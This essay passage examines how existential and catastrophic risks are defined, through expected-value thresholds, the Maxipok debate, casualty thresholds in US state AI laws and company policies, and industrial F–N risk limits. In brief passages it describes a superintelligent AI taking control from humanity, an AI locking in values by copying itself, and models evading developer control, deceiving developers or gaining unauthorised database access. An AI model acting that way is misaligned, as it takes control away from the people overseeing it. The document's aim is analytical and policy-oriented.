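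*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) considers a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. An existential catastrophe is supposed to be permanent, so calling this regime one is odd because humanity might recover. But excluding it would leave out something that people should avoid for exactly the same reasons. The paper concludes that "potential isn't binary" and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability.

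This solves the problem of the slight chance, but "large fraction" is a cut point, just as "drastic" and "very little" are. Greaves makes it explicit. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α · (E[V] − E[V given X])

The left side is the expected value lost through the event, and the bracket on the right is what humanity would lose through extinction. The large fraction is α, which Greaves suggests setting at 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts that the choice is somewhat vague or arbitrary, and considers this desirable because the concept is vague in the same way.

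### Greaves's choices

One could instead wait to see how much value an event actually destroys. But then, when a dictatorship took over, nobody could be sure whether an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still fall. Harmless acts could also count as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines that helping someone across the road changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born, and that one of these people founds a permanent tyranny a century later. She finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, but she doesn't think doing so would lead anyone to spend money badly.

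Definitions based on "potential" depend on what the word means. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, hardly anything reduces it. Greaves describes a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, under which the best possible future is as good as before. If potential means how well things would go with humanity acting as wisely as it could, the dictatorship again hardly reduces it, since wise rulers would give up power. In her view, the definition should use expected value instead and drop the word "potential".

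Expected value requires probabilities, and people disagree about which kind to use. A person's own confidence is a poor basis, since a bad day might make someone gloomier about the future without being a catastrophe. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, those the available evidence supports, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective ones.

Evidential probabilities lead to a puzzle about bad news. Suppose a dictatorship is permanent, but on their evidence, its subjects have a 60% chance of overthrowing it. When they discover the truth, the expected value of their future falls to almost nothing. If we compare the prospects with and without this news, the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by asking what the discovery would cause. Because it doesn't make the regime any more permanent, the catastrophe was the takeover.

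She also considers adding a condition that the loss be permanent. Without it, a sadist could cause an existential catastrophe by creating an astronomical number of people this century who were tortured and all soon died, even if history then went on as before.

### Three test cases

To compare the definitions, let the expected value of the future be 100 units today and 0 after extinction.

- **A collapse.** Civilisation collapses and has a 40% chance of recovering fully. If it doesn't recover, the future is worth almost nothing. The expected value falls to 40.
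- **A stable dictatorship.** A regime has a 1% chance of falling, after which humanity would recover fully. Otherwise the future is worth almost nothing. The expected value falls to 1.
- **A lasting loss of 30%.** Humanity adopts a world constitution that it can never change, and every possible future is 30% less valuable as a result. The expected value falls to 70.

| Test | Collapse | Dictatorship | Lasting 30% loss |
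|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| More than 50% of expected value lost | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than 90% of expected value lost | No | Yes | No |
| More than 50% of value lost in the end | 60% chance | 99% chance | No |
| Fall in value of the best possible future | None | None | 30% |

The collapse is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. The classification also depends on the estimated chance of recovery. If that estimate were 55%, the loss would be only 45%, too small for either threshold. The bottom row ranks the cases in almost the reverse order of severity, because only the mildest case completely rules out the best futures.

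A threshold set as a fraction has another odd result. If the last hope of escaping the dictatorship disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. That second event removes 1 unit, while the constitution removes 30 and doesn't qualify. Seven successive losses, each 30% of what remains, would leave about 8 units without any single event reaching either threshold, but an analyst who treated all seven as one event would find an existential catastrophe. Ranking the three cases by units lost (60, 99 and 30) avoids these difficulties.

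### Why deaths cannot rank them

Suppose the collapse follows a war that kills 4 billion people, the dictators seize power in a coup that kills 10,000, and the constitution kills nobody. Measured by deaths, the war is 400,000 times as bad as the coup, even though the coup destroys more of humanity's future. No formula for converting deaths into value could correct this, because a coup that kills 10,000 people might lead to ten years of tyranny or to permanent tyranny.

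Bostrom presents a graph of world population over the last century, on which the world wars and the 1918 influenza are barely visible. He thinks an existential catastrophe would be especially bad because of the future it would destroy, not because it would show up clearly on such a graph.

This matters in practice because of AI. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a superintelligent AI system that takes control from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Such a takeover might kill few people or none. They also note that people might hand control to AI voluntarily, which need not involve any violence.

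A casualty threshold would miss a peaceful takeover, in which nobody dies. Step (5) of the argument against cut points proposes replacing the threshold with a smooth curve, but a curve that measures deaths would also give such a takeover no weight. Counting deaths can also make an event look like an existential catastrophe when it may not be one. Greaves allows that if AI replaced humanity but went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe.

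The obvious remedy is to measure the value lost instead of the deaths, but the result then depends heavily on what the future could have contained. An AI system might take the rest of the universe for worthless purposes but leave a billion people living well on Earth for a billion years. Humanity would lose nothing by Bostrom's most conservative estimate of its potential, 10^16 lives, which assumes that same population and no settlement of space. His estimate with space settlement is at least 10^34 years of human life, compared with 10^18 on Earth alone, so by that measure humanity would lose more than 99.99% of its future.

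If a catastrophe's badness is measured by the value lost, badness can't jump as the loss increases, because the two are the same quantity. There could still be a natural line between existential and other catastrophes if possible futures fell into two groups, one nearly worthless and one nearly as good as possible.

### The rule that needs two groups

Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, depends on something like this division. His case for it begins with the number of people who could live in the future. If 10^16 lives are at stake, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. He doesn't treat the rule as absolute, because there are other moral aims.

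The size of the future doesn't by itself justify the rule, because a small improvement to a vast future is also vast. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two ways an action can help. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript b marks what happens if someone wastes the money or time at their disposal, and x marks what happens if they take action x. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the gain from x is

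(Pₓ − P_b) · K_b + Pₓ · (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the surviving futures. Maxipok includes only the first term.

One example is a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but permanently make civilisation more authoritarian and 5% less valuable. With K_b at 100, the first term, from the lower extinction risk, is +1, and the second, from the less valuable future, is −5. Under Maxipok, the world government is preferable, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

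The second term would hardly matter if all surviving futures were about equally good. Dichotomy bears on whether they are. Its precise form includes the further claim that nothing anyone does can move futures out of the two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

Any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it achieved 90%. One reason is that very rich people eventually run out of selfish uses for money, so even a weak wish to do good might direct most of their spending. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people may keep spending on some selfish desires, such as living as long as possible, and that those who want to do good may be wrong about what is good. An immortal dictator could also learn what was right and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.

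One reader of *Against Maxipok*, the authors' forum summary, argues that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, should converge in their views as they share evidence. Their societies might then become similar even if they all ended up mistaken. The argument doesn't apply to people who want something else.

A world of 100 billion free and happy people may seem close to the best possible. If value does have a ceiling, most futures without a disaster might end up near it, but it would have to be low enough for most of them to reach and high enough that humanity hasn't already reached it. The badness of suffering also seems to have no similar limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero, and humanity's survival might even be bad on average.

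**The best use of resources is far better than the rest.** If the best use produced a thousand times as much value as nearly all other likely uses, every future that missed it would be close to worthless. The evidence is thin and conflicting. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a narrower range of intensities. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this argument.

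Their best objection applies even if the third argument is right. Different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently. If the groups that find the best use control 40% of the resources, the future achieves about 40% of its possible value, and any other percentage is equally possible.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should give some weight to the futures in between. Suppose a reform would make surviving futures 2% better if Dichotomy is false and no better if it is true. With even odds and equal stakes either way, the reform is worth about as much as removing one percentage point of extinction risk. They acknowledge that the stakes may not be equal. If the best futures would be far better in the case where Dichotomy is true, that case could dominate the average. They answer that the methods of comparison that give this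 result would also let ever more extreme theories of value dominate, however unlikely.

Maxipok could be right even if Dichotomy were false, provided that only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think other events could also have lasting effects through what they call lock-in, when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely to leave. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking that its goals hadn't changed. Groups that settled distant stars might also defend them successfully against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. The reader who defended convergence doubts that lock-in would last, because even an AI system with fixed goals would keep encountering new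 evidence, which might change how it understood those goals.

### Replies in defence of the rule

Several readers of *Against Maxipok* defend the rule on practical grounds. One would keep it as a heuristic, arguing that anyone who gives up a rule of thumb needs a better one and that counterexamples don't provide it. Another points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Both are reasonable arguments for Maxipok as a convenient policy, but neither is a reason to think that futures fall into two distinct groups.

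The reader who defended convergence also uses the argument about divided resources to support the opposite conclusion. If space were split among a vast number of groups, their successes and failures would average out, so all surviving futures would be worth about the same. With a million independent groups, each with a 30% chance of using its share well, the proportion of space used well would almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 30%. With three groups, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This is correct if each group's chance is fixed at 30%, but that chance might change. If better moral ideas spread before the settlement of space and raised it to 33%, the whole future would be worth a tenth more.

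One reader who would keep Maxipok as a heuristic suggests in reply that most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes would leave civilisation with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. On this view, such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and losses of 5% or 30% would be rare. The reader allows exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

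If this is right, it hardly matters whether a definition requires the loss of 50% or 90% of the future's actual value, because few lock-ins would fall between the two. But the reader offers it as an intuition, and there is no record of permanent lock-ins to check it against. It seems most plausible if the best use of resources is far better than the others, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether it is.

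Under a definition based on expected value, even dividing futures perfectly into two groups would not settle which events are existential catastrophes, because an event can shift any amount of probability from the good group to the bad one. The collapse with a 40% chance of recovery ends in either a full recovery or an almost worthless future. Its expected loss is 60%, so it qualifies under one threshold and not the other.

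## When a cut point is arbitrary: casualty thresholds in law and company policy

Nobody can measure the value of humanity's future, so a threshold set as a share of that value is hard to apply. Lawmakers use simpler measures: deaths, injuries and dollars. Critics can still call these legal thresholds arbitrary, but they may mean any of three things by that.

A critic who calls California's threshold of more than 50 people arbitrary may mean that it doesn't fall in a gap in the severity distribution, since incidents with 45 victims are about as common as incidents with 55. They may mean that the fifty-first death is no worse than the fiftieth. Or they may mean that nobody has a reason to choose 50 instead of 40 or 100.

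There can be a good reason to choose a particular threshold even without a gap or a jump. Suppose a state office can investigate 20 AI incidents a year, so it sets its threshold at the severity that about 20 incidents a year exceed. The threshold depends on the size of the office's staff, and incidents just above and just below it are nearly alike. But a gap may leave no reason to prefer one number within it to another. If an engineered virus would kill either 30 people or at least 100 million, thresholds of 1,000 and 1 million deaths would classify every outcome the same way.

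The records of wars, epidemics and terrorism show no sign of a gap at any of the casualty thresholds in use, and hardly anyone thinks an event suddenly becomes much worse at the fifty-first death or the ten-millionth. Whether a threshold needs such a gap in the records or jump in badness is a separate question.

### The paradox of the heap

The idea that a continuous range can't contain a real distinction resembles an ancient puzzle usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. The same reasoning applies to death tolls. An accident that kills one person is not a global catastrophe, and one more death never turns a lesser event into a global catastrophe. After 8 billion steps, we conclude that everyone's death is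 not a global catastrophe.

That is absurd, so the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where. Timothy Williamson argues that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can know the number. Others hold that calling something a "heap" can be true to a degree. If each death made the description "global catastrophe" truer by one part in 8 billion, no single death would make a noticeable difference, but 8 billion deaths would take the description from entirely false to entirely true.

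On both views, things on either side of a blurred boundary can still differ greatly. We can imagine a series of events, each killing one more person than the last, that runs from a poisoned water supply that kills 60 people to a virus that kills 60 million. The virus is still a far worse disaster. Premises (1) and (3) of the argument against cut points therefore show at most that the distinction between catastrophes and lesser disasters has no exact natural boundary, not that the distinction is a mistake.

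The paradox does not support any particular number, however, and critics of thresholds have a good reply to it. People talk about heaps because they seldom count grains, but someone who has weighed the sand can report its weight instead. Likewise, if analysts can estimate how severe an event would be, they may not need to call it a catastrophe before deciding how much it matters.

### The numbers in the texts

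The threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion is only part of the definition in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", the harm must come from a single incident, and an advanced model must materially contribute to the harm. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

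New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), is nearly word for word the same and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes effect on the same day, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as "virtually identical" to the other two. Legislators could have chosen a different number, as another Illinois bill shows. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* set its line for "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage.

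There is no equivalent national law. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft federal bill largely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must instead identify a model's systemic risks before releasing it, estimate how likely and how severe those risks are, and decide whether the level of risk is acceptable.

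AI companies have set their own thresholds much higher than American states have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. An incident that killed 500 people could therefore be catastrophic under California's law but fall below both companies' thresholds. Large developers can't rely on their own definitions alone, because California requires them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

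Most of these thresholds pair a number of people with a sum of money. Dividing the sum by the number of people gives the financial loss equivalent to one victim under each threshold.

| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois (Senate Bill 315) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 20 million |
| California's draft of July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 10 million |
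| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly 100 million |
| Top level in the Delphi survey | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion or more | 100,000 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | 1 million |
| A tenth of humanity | About 830 million killed | None | – |

The implied values differ by a factor of about a thousand. Whoever set a threshold may not have meant its two parts to be exactly equivalent, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms they place at one level may not be equally bad. Still, between July and September 2025, California's legislators halved the number of people in their threshold and left the dollar figure unchanged, which doubled the implied value of a victim. They probably didn't derive either figure from the other.

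The thresholds also differ in what they count. The state laws count serious injuries the same as deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills no one can qualify, even though one that kills exactly 50 and does no other harm can't. A threshold of a tenth of humanity is a share, so the number of deaths it requires rises as the population grows. At the time of the Black Death, it would have been about 39 million.

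### Looking for a reason for the number

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the July draft, in which the casualty threshold was still more than 100 people. The committee's September analysis covers the version with a threshold of 50 and explains why the definition is limited to certain kinds of conduct. A working group convened by the governor had advised legislators to concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technologies, and before advanced AI, designing a new pathogen or launching a large cyberattack took expert knowledge. The September analysis does not similarly explain the number.

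The September analysis also lists the main ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections. The list doesn't include lowering the line to 50, which widened the definition. The definition also became narrower in one respect, because the July draft counted the harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final law counts only the harm from a single incident. Perhaps legislators accepted a lower number in return for counting harm more narrowly, but that is a guess.

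New York's reason is easier to find. Its governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the state's law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Alignment is a good reason to use the same number, since a company can then assess each model once against a single definition, but it doesn't favour 50 over any other number. If California had kept its line at 100, New York would have had the same reason to choose 100.

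A threshold with no recorded reason is less worrying if someone regularly reconsiders it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but "catastrophic risk" is not on its list of definitions to review. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the office that administers it to publish a report each year from 2028 with any updates it recommends to any part of the article, which includes the casualty threshold of 50.

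The threshold of 10% of humanity is slightly better justified. Kemp and colleagues chose 10% because a loss of that size has historical precedents, and 25% because a loss of that size has none. This explains why they wanted a threshold on each side of the historical record, but not why the lower one is 10% instead of 8%.

### How much the exact number matters

The lack of a reason for choosing 50 matters because a nearby threshold can give quite different results. Under a power law, the share of events above 50 deaths that also exceed 100 is 2^(−a). With the exponent for wars, a = 0.53, that share is 69%, so raising the threshold from 50 to 100 removes about 31% of the qualifying events. With the exponent for terrorism, a = 1.4, it removes about 62%.

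Both exponents are borrowed for illustration because nobody has a reliable one for AI incidents. Clauset fitted the war exponent only above 7,061 battle deaths, but the example applies it down to 50. The example also counts only deaths and assumes that the power law continues up to a ceiling of 8 billion.

Raising the line from 50 deaths to 100 has a very different effect on expected deaths. With a = 0.53, events that kill between 50 and 100 people account for only about 0.005% of the expected deaths from all events above 50, so the higher line still covers almost all of them. If no event could kill more than a million people, the share would still be only about 0.4%. With a = 1.4, the higher line leaves out 24% of the expected deaths. The next table shows the effect of raising the line further.

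| Line moves from 50 deaths to | Events still covered, a = 0.53 | Events still covered, a = 1.4 | Expected deaths still covered, a = 0.53 | Expected deaths still covered, a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 38% | 99.99% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 16% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 98.5% | 2% |
| 800 million | 0.01% | Almost none | 66% | 0.08% |

If harm from AI resembled war, a regulator who cared only about expected deaths could choose almost any threshold up to a million deaths. If it resembled terrorism, a threshold of 5,000 would miss most of the expected deaths, and even the choice between 50 and 100 would matter. A regulator who wanted to learn from incidents would care about the number of events above the threshold, which falls quickly as the threshold rises under either exponent.

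The rest of the legal definition is also much less exact than the number. A risk has to be "material", but California's list of definitions doesn't specify how likely that is. Suppose one court requires a 1% chance of more than 50 deaths and another requires only a 0.1% chance. With a = 1.4, the first court's test would cover the same hazards as a 0.1% chance of more than about 260 deaths. With a = 0.53, that figure would be about 3,900 deaths. How a court interprets "material" could therefore matter more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100 deaths.

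### Why a law may need a line anyway

A company has to know whether it must file a report, and a court must be able to tell whether the company broke the law by not filing one. Speed limits and ages of majority exist for similar reasons, although a driver at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 70, and people don't suddenly become wiser when they turn eighteen. If officials instead judged how dangerous each driver is and how mature each teenager is, their decisions might follow the underlying differences more closely, but people could not predict them, and there would be more room for mistakes and favouritism.

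Such a line can be justified even if its exact position is a convention. Its defenders need to explain why there should be a line at all and why it belongs in roughly that place, but they don't need to justify the exact number. For example, someone who defends a voting age of 18 should be able to explain why it is not 8 or 40, but doesn't have to explain why it is not 18 and one month.

California's law includes criteria for drawing a good line, though they apply to which companies the law covers. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. When the Department of Technology reviews these definitions, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

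A casualty threshold does worse on all of these criteria. A company can count its computing operations, but it can only forecast how many people a model might kill, and those forecasts may span several orders of magnitude. The comparison with a speed limit works better after an incident, when investigators can count the victims.

The law's purpose is a reason to keep the number fairly low. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies. Small incidents are much more common than large ones, so a low threshold produces evidence sooner. With a = 1.4, a threshold of 50 covers about 2.6 times as many incidents as a threshold of 100, and about 630 times as many as a threshold of 5,000. This supports a threshold in the tens or low hundreds over one in the thousands, although it doesn't show whether 50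 is better than 60.

### What a line costs

Harm just below a threshold can fall outside the rules. Ten attacks that each killed 40 people would kill 400 in all, but none would meet California's threshold if a court treated them as separate incidents. The July draft might have covered them as one scheme.

The lower threshold for reporting creates a similar problem. California requires developers to report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The July draft required them to report any unauthorised access to the weights, even if no one was harmed.

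Singer and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If such an incident hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if it caused catastrophic property damage or if the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Near misses may be the best available warning of something worse, so a reporting rule that depends on injuries leaves out useful evidence. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

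Thresholds also lead to disputes about classification. Neither California's list of definitions nor New York's includes "serious injury" or "single incident". Suppose a chemical attack planned with an AI system kills 30 people and puts another 40 in hospital. It crosses the threshold only if at least 21 of the 40 have serious injuries. If a virus spread for two years, lawyers could argue over whether all the infections belonged to a single incident. They could also argue over whether the model had "materially" contributed when its user also had textbooks and a laboratory.

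The definition excludes some kinds of harm no matter how many people die. If a model's bad medical advice killed 500 people, the incident probably wouldn't qualify, because bad advice is not among the kinds of conduct listed.

Above the threshold, the law treats risks of very different sizes alike. A risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 6 billion both count as catastrophic. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident of either size in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, even to one person. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules is also the same for both risks. It is $1 million in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

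This false equality would be a serious fault in a law that decided how much to spend on preventing each risk. It matters less in one that mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, because regulators can look more closely at the worst cases once they know about them. The preamble to California's law says companies should take care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the duties that follow set no such proportion.

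The European code avoids a single cut-off for severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents vary with how severe they are. For instance, a company has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure. But the code leaves companies to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so two companies could reach different decisions about the same risk, and outsiders would find it harder to show that either had broken a rule.

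More thresholds would reduce the false equality between events of very different sizes without leaving everything to a company's judgement. California already allows companies to use several tiers when they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Nine tiers of severity, each starting at ten times the death toll of the one below, would cover everything from 50 deaths to 8 billion, and no two events in the same tier would differ by more than a factor of ten. An event with 499 deaths would still fall into a lower tier than one with 501, but a mistake at that boundary would matter less if neighbouring tiers carried similar duties.

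## Weighting harm smoothly by severity

Nine tiers are less crude than a single threshold, and more tiers would be less crude still. A severity weighting removes the boundaries entirely by giving every death toll its own weight. Whoever chooses the weighting still has to decide how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones that kill the same total number of people.

### Three formulas

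The simplest weighting counts deaths, so W(N) = N. An accident that kills 1,000 people then matters as much as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. An analyst who uses this weighting ranks projects by how many deaths each would prevent on average.

A power weighting, W(N) = N^k, makes large disasters count for more than their death tolls if k is above 1. One event that kills N people then matters N^(k−1) times as much as N separate deaths. With k = 1.2, a disaster with a million victims counts as much as 16 million separate deaths. With k = 2, it counts as much as a trillion. If k is below 1, large disasters count for less than their death tolls.

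The third weighting adds the risk to humanity's future:

W(N) = N + q(N) · V

This is the expected-loss formula used to examine Parfit's comparison, with each death counted as one unit. q(N) is the chance that a disaster with N deaths ends humanity's future, and V is the number of future lives at stake. Separate deaths don't threaten that future, so one event that kills N people matters 1 + q(N) · V/N times as much as N separate deaths.

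| Weighting | One disaster with a million deaths, compared with a million separate deaths | One war that kills 99% of humanity, compared with as many separate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| N | Equal | Equal |
| N^1.2 | 16 times as bad | 95 times as bad |
| N + q(N) · V, with V = 130 billion | About equal | 1.3 times as bad |
| N + q(N) · V, with V = 10^16 | Equal if q is 0, twice as bad if q is 1 in 10 billion | 22,000 times as bad |

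The last row is uncertain even for disasters with many precedents. Nobody can distinguish a 1 in 10 billion chance of non-recovery from zero, but including that chance doubles the weight of an epidemic that kills a million people.

The choice of k can matter as much as the tail exponent a. Under a power law, each tenfold band of severity has 10^(k−a) times the total weight of the band below. For expected deaths, k = 1, so the ratio is 10^(1−a). The exponent for terrorism is 1.4, which means small attacks account for most of the deaths. But someone who squared each death toll (k = 2) would find the weight rising fourfold with each band, and would worry most about the largest attacks.

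### Limits on industrial accidents

Engineers have faced this choice for decades, because a chemical plant might have several minor accidents and, very rarely, one that kills hundreds of its neighbours. They plot the risk as an F–N curve, which gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. It is a survival curve multiplied by the number of accidents per year. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, and TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual form:

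F(n) ≤ C/n^α

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α is the slope of the line on logarithmic axes. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, so the line allows the same expected deaths in every tenfold range of death tolls. If α is 2, they must be a hundred times as rare, so each range may contribute only a tenth of the expected deaths of the range below. TU Delft calls the first line risk-neutral and the second risk-averse.

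Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) specifies one point on the graph. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based its criteria on Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criteria are guidelines to interpret with common sense and may not suit hazards such as a burst dam. When HSE later estimated the risks around some 1,400 hazardous sites, about 50 exceeded the limit.

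HSE's figure of 50 deaths happens to match California's threshold, but HSE pairs it with a frequency. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, draws a line with a slope of 1 through that point, which makes C equal to 0.01.

The Dutch line is steeper. South Holland's provincial policy rule, *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), gives three points on the line, and they match the Delft textbook's values of C = 0.001 and α = 2.

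| Deaths in one accident | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times as strict as the British limit at 10 deaths and 10,000 times as strict at 1,000. The difference is smaller in practice, because British operators must reduce risks well below the limit wherever reasonably practicable, while the Dutch line is a reference value that officials may exceed if they can justify it. For transport routes, South Holland also allows ten times the frequency per kilometre.

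The Dutch slope follows from a more general criterion that engineers developed for floods:

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year and σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly toll varies. Here k is an index of risk aversion, usually set at 3, and β is larger for risks that people choose to take. An accident with a small yearly chance p of killing N people has a standard deviation of about N√p, far more than its expected toll of pN. If 1,000 independent sites each have this risk, the national standard deviation is √1000 · N√p. TU Delft sets β at 0.03 for chemical sites, so the limit is 3 deaths. Ignoring the small E(N) gives

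3 · √1000 · N√p ≤ 3, and therefore p ≤ 0.001/N²

This is the Dutch line, whose slope of 2 comes from penalising variation in the yearly toll. That penalty requires a reason to regard variation as bad in itself. South Holland's reason is that the reference value should help prevent social disruption, which a single large accident may cause when many small ones would not.

A limit line is still a kind of cut point, drawn on two axes instead of one. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that such lines can produce inconsistent decisions. For example, a plant whose only possible accident kills exactly 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years fails the British test, with 0.0125 expected deaths per year. A plant that has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, each as often as the line permits, passes. Yet it has 0.075 expected deaths per year, six times as many, and its worst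 accident is 20 times as deadly. A severity weighting would rank the plants correctly because it adds up the harm from all possible accidents.

HSE moved in that direction in its guidance. It reported that research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. But Neilson and Nicholls, in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, describe a planned British guideline under which operators would still compare their F–N curves with HSE's criteria.

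Neither line was meant for hazards with tails like those of war. If a hazard with an exponent of 0.53 exactly met the British limit at 50 deaths, it would exceed the extended line about a hundredfold at a million deaths. Any power law with a tail exponent below the slope of the line exceeds it at high enough death tolls, so meeting the limit for small accidents would be weak evidence about the danger of large ones.

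### Catastrophes and fairness

Under the Dutch line, one accident with 100 deaths counts as worse than 100 accidents with one death each. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that this preference can conflict with another common preference, for sharing risk equally.

Under an unequal plan, one of two workers, known in advance, will certainly die and the other is safe. Under an equal plan, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both plans cause one death on average, and someone who wants to share risk fairly would choose the equal plan. But that plan has a 25% chance of killing both workers, while the unequal plan always kills exactly one.

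Let D(n) be the badness of n deaths, with D(0) = 0. If badness depends only on the number of deaths, someone who prefers the equal plan must accept that

0.5 · D(1) + 0.25 · D(2) < D(1), and therefore D(2) < 2 · D(1)

Two deaths together would then be less than twice as bad as one death, whereas aversion to catastrophes requires them to be more than twice as bad. The conflict persists in larger groups. Making two people's independent risks more equal always raises the chance that both die and the chance that neither does.

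Both preferences can be satisfied if the risks need not be independent. A coin toss could decide which worker dies, so that each has a 50% chance of dying and there are never two deaths. But a formula based only on the number of deaths can't distinguish this plan from the unequal one, since exactly one person dies under each. No severity weighting of this kind can include fairness between individuals, so anyone who cares about fairness has to assess it separately.

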